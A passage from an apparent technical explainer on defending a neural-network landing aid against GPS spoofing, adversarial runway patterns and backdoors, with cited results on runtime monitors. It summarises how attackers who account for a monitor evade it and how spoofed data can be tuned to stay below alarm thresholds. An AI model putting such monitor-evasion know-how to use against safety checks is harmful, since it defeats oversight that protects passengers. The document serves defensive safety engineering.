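That condition is hard to guarantee if the second source depends on satellites. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) warns that false satellite positions can cause errors to accumulate in an aircraft's inertial reference system. The cross-check would therefore need a ground-based signal or an inertial unit that satellite data does not correct.

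Attackers can also design false data to pass a cross-check. *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (Panda, 2026) simulates a drone that predicts its position from inertial sensors and compares the prediction with each satellite position. A large difference suggests spoofing. A search program looks for false positions that keep this difference small while harming the drone's learned navigation as much as possible.

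| | Before the search, or with a simpler attack | With the attacks the search found |
|---|---|---|
| Missions completed | About 98% | 28 to 29% |
| Median collision rate | 2% | 70 to 72% |
| Flights on which a learned detector raised an alarm | About 100% | 10 to 15% |

The mission and collision figures compare attacked flights with normal ones, while the alarm figures compare the new attacks with conventional ones. On short stretches of flight, detection fell almost to chance. Panda's attacker needed to know how the drone combined its sensor readings, which is easy to find out for open-source flight software, but did not need to know the drone's full physics. An airliner is harder to push off course than a small drone among moving obstacles. Still, a satellite position may be unsafe to follow even if the navigation filter accepts it.

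*MIXED-SENSE* (2024) describes a similar attack, in which a rogue drone rebroadcasts satellite signals to lead another drone along a path chosen to stay below that drone's alarm threshold. Four cameras on a separate network exposed the attack by measuring the victim's position. In a landing aid, the camera could provide a similar check on satellite data. The aircraft could detect a disagreement between the two sources, but it would need a third to determine which was wrong.

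Most of the evidence on attacks against combined sensors comes from road vehicles. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks, reports that combining sensors makes a vehicle more robust when only one is under attack. A separate review, also titled *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), found 48 studies of attacks on vehicles' perception, of which only seven concerned combined sensors. Only a minority of the 48 studies successfully tested their attacks in realistic weather and light. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes 3D-printed objects that fooled a camera and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, at the same time. One shape can mislead both sensors because both observe the object's surface. A lidar would therefore be a weaker check on a landing camera than an inertial unit, which measures the aircraft's own motion.

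### Adding a monitor and a simpler backup

In run-time assurance, a simple, well-tested program monitors a complex one and takes over when it is about to do something unsafe. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls this the most likely near-term way to certify advanced control systems such as neural networks, and names the standard ASTM F3269-21 and its predecessor as the first recommendations for doing so. The backup also needs limits because it can take control of the aircraft. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) requires it to act only when necessary and to stay within the aircraft's structural limits. The designers must also set acceptable rates of false alarms and missed detections, and plan for the backup's failure.

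*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test to the example. The test added three monitors to a runway detector. The first checked whether the aircraft was within the permitted approach path, the second looked for unusual brightness, colour, detail or edges in the picture, and the third compared signals inside the network with those it produces when it is right. The test used 2,212 synthetic pictures of 79 runways that the network had not seen in training.

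| Monitor | Network wrong, monitor rejects | Network wrong, monitor accepts | Network right, monitor rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Approach path | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Unusual picture | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Signals inside the network | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

The percentages are shares of all pictures. Together the monitors caught almost half the network's errors, but the network had correctly read three-quarters of the pictures they rejected. When the researchers added camera noise, the unusual-picture monitor caught every error by rejecting nearly every picture. Dario and colleagues conclude that a system with monitors like these is not yet available often enough for safety-critical use.

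One reason a monitor needs 3 seconds is that a developer could reduce false alarms by waiting until it has rejected most pictures over that time. Waiting helps less than it would if false alarms were independent, because glare that spoils one picture usually spoils the next. At 20 pictures a second, 60 independent false alarms in a row would be almost impossible. The test judged pictures one at a time, so it did not measure how many complete approaches a monitor would interrupt. If a monitor wrongly interrupted one approach in 1,000, an airport with 500 landings a day would average one unnecessary go-around every two days.

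The monitors might do worse against an attacker. Dario and colleagues classify deliberate attacks as errors on data that looks familiar. Because the aircraft is on the correct path and the image looks ordinary, only the monitor inside the network has much chance of detecting the attack. Dario and colleagues tested that monitor on blur, fog, noise and brightness, but not on attacks. This gap is common. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) points out that standard tests of such monitors cover natural changes and corruption.

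Results from ordinary image recognition suggest how much less protection a monitor gives when the attacker accounts for it. *TriScore* (2026) introduces a monitor for image classifiers and tests it with a threshold that rejects 5 per cent of normal pictures. On one network, an attack aimed only at the classifier got 16 per cent of pictures misread and past the monitor, while an attack aimed at both got 99 per cent through. The best attack on each of the four networks succeeded with 86 to 99 per cent of pictures. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), detection by another monitor fell from 100 per cent to zero once the attacker accounted for it, even when the attacker had practised on a different copy of the monitor.

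Those attackers edited the picture file directly, as someone uploading to the photo service could. A printed pattern gives an attacker much less control, so the percentages probably overstate the risk to the landing aid. They are still a good reason not to rely on a monitor whose only input is the same picture the network receives.

A monitor can instead use facts about the world that the attacker cannot change. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) adapts a check that satellite receivers use to find a faulty signal.

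1. The network estimates where the runway's four corners are in the picture and how uncertain each estimate is.
2. A program finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit all four.
3. From that position, it calculates where the corners of the real runway, whose dimensions it knows, should appear.
4. If the calculated corners are too far from the network's estimates, given the uncertainty, it rejects the result.

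When the researchers moved the far end of the runway by 184 metres, the check clearly separated the altered results from normal ones, because no aircraft position could explain them. But if all four corners have the same error, a wrong aircraft position can fit them perfectly, and the check does not detect the error. The attack in the worked example could be of this kind, because shifting the whole runway sideways in the picture looks much the same as turning the aircraft slightly. The aid would therefore also have to compare its result with an independent measurement of heading.

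Extra cameras may not protect a landing aid from attack. Paul and colleagues designed a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline after touchdown, with cameras on the nose and both wings and a neural network for each. They rate both loss of steering and incorrect steering as catastrophic. The flight management computer announces a failure when all three results disagree for 10 consecutive cycles. All three cameras would see a pattern on the runway, and if it shifted their results by the same amount, the computer would not announce a failure. The design also requires training on all known "non-adversarial" variations, but not on deliberate ones. Even when the results disagree, the distance the aircraft travels before the announcement depends on the cycle rate. At 70 metres a second, it travels 35 metres in 10 cycles if the computer runs 20 cycles a second, but 700 metres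 if it runs one.

Once the monitor raises an alarm, the backup has to do something safe, and on the ground it can brake. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023), a simulated aircraft that had to stay within 6 metres of the centreline stopped when its monitor flagged the camera as unreliable. More than 80 per cent of the runs it stopped would otherwise have failed, and there were hardly any false alarms. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) describes a taxiing aircraft that slows down each time its failure detector rejects an image. The extra computing reduced the system's rate from 33 to 25 cycles a second, which at landing speed would add less than a metre to the distance travelled between updates.

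An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so the landing aid's backup would have to follow the instrument landing signal or use inertial sensors to hold the last trusted path. That path must date from before the attack, because the position the aid reported when the alarm sounded would already include the effect of 3 seconds of false guidance.

### Limits on use and the go-around

Restricting when crews may use the aid takes away the attacker's best opportunities. Dario and colleagues allow their detector to be used only in clear daylight, on an unobstructed runway with distinctive markings. The aircraft must be within 3 nautical miles, on a descent of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and banked no more than 10 degrees. Lighting had a large effect in the study by Paul and colleagues, where a network trained in all four lighting conditions had about four times the mean squared error at night that it had in the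 afternoon.

A computer has to enforce these limits, and it may get its information from a source an attacker can reach. If the approach-path monitor gets the aircraft's position from satellites, a spoofed signal could make the monitor reject a good approach or accept a bad one. A rule that restricts use to clear weather is harder to defeat, because the pilots can see the weather for themselves.

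The go-around works only if the alarm comes early enough. Suppose the aircraft sinks another 10 metres after the crew applies power. At a descent of three degrees, the distance the crew needs after the alarm is

70 × 4 + 10 / tan 3° ≈ 470 metres

The alarm at 790 metres comes early enough for the aircraft to climb away from about 17 metres above the ground. The alarm at 290 metres, from the looser threshold, comes too late to prevent touchdown. Because the aircraft travels 210 metres before the monitor raises the alarm, the crew can avoid touching down only if the attack begins at least 680 metres out. An automatic go-around that took 1 second instead of 4 would reduce this distance to 470 metres.

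An attacker might therefore wait until the last 680 metres, but has less room there to move the aircraft sideways. On the 45-metre runway, the aircraft's middle can be 18.5 metres from the centreline before a wheel leaves the edge, and moving it that far within 680 metres requires a turn of about 1.6 degrees. If the autopilot refuses guidance that would take the aircraft more than 1 degree away from the runway's direction, the largest error is about 12 metres, so the wheels stay on the runway even if nobody detects the attack. On a 30-metre runway the margin is only 11 metres, so the manufacturer would have to tighten the limit or exclude narrow runways. These figures leave out wind and the time an aircraft takes to turn, which a real analysis would have to include.

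Pilots may also fail to act on an alarm, or may get none. Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, tested 30 student pilots in a simulated light aircraft. In one scenario, false guidance on the approach to Tampa led towards the parallel runway, in weather too poor to check by looking outside. Before flying, the students rated their confidence in GPS at 4.78 out of 6 on average. The most experienced were the most confident, although the difference between groups was statistically weak. If trust in a landing aid also grows with experience, experience alone will not make pilots more likely to question it.

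### What disappears and what remains

Several threats to the photo service disappear when the network moves to the aircraft. Strangers can no longer upload edited files or send thousands of queries, there are no users' pictures to steal, and nobody can use a runway detector to trace a person.

Poisoning is still a threat. If the developer starts from the photo service's network, any backdoor in it may survive the further training on runway pictures, so the public network's history becomes part of the landing aid's supply chain. Attackers can also practise on the public version, and patterns may transfer better between two versions of one network than they did between the unrelated networks in the drone tests.

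The protections deal with the remaining threats unevenly.

| Threat | Protection that helps most | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A pattern that shifts the whole runway | An independent sensor with a tight threshold | Small errors below the threshold |
| A pattern that distorts the runway's shape | The check on the four corners | The attacker finds a distortion that fits a real position |
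| A backdoor in the network | An independent sensor, and a limit on how far the aid can turn the aircraft | Every aircraft with the model has the same flaw |
| False satellite data | A ground-based or purely inertial check | The two sources disagree and the aid becomes unusable |
| Deliberate false alarms | A backup that can complete the landing | Repeated go-arounds use up fuel |

The last threat did not exist in the photo service, where a false alarm disrupts only one user's search. An aircraft that has already gone around twice may not have enough fuel for another attempt, so the crew needs a way to land with the aid switched off.

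The most dangerous remaining attack combines a pattern on the ground with a false radio signal that agrees with it, at a time when the pilots cannot see the runway. Limiting the aid to clear daylight protects against this because the crew can compare its guidance with the view outside. But that is also when they need the aid least, and the manufacturer will be under commercial pressure to extend it to night and fog. If it does, the engineers have to remove the crew's view from the fallback row and repeat the calculation.
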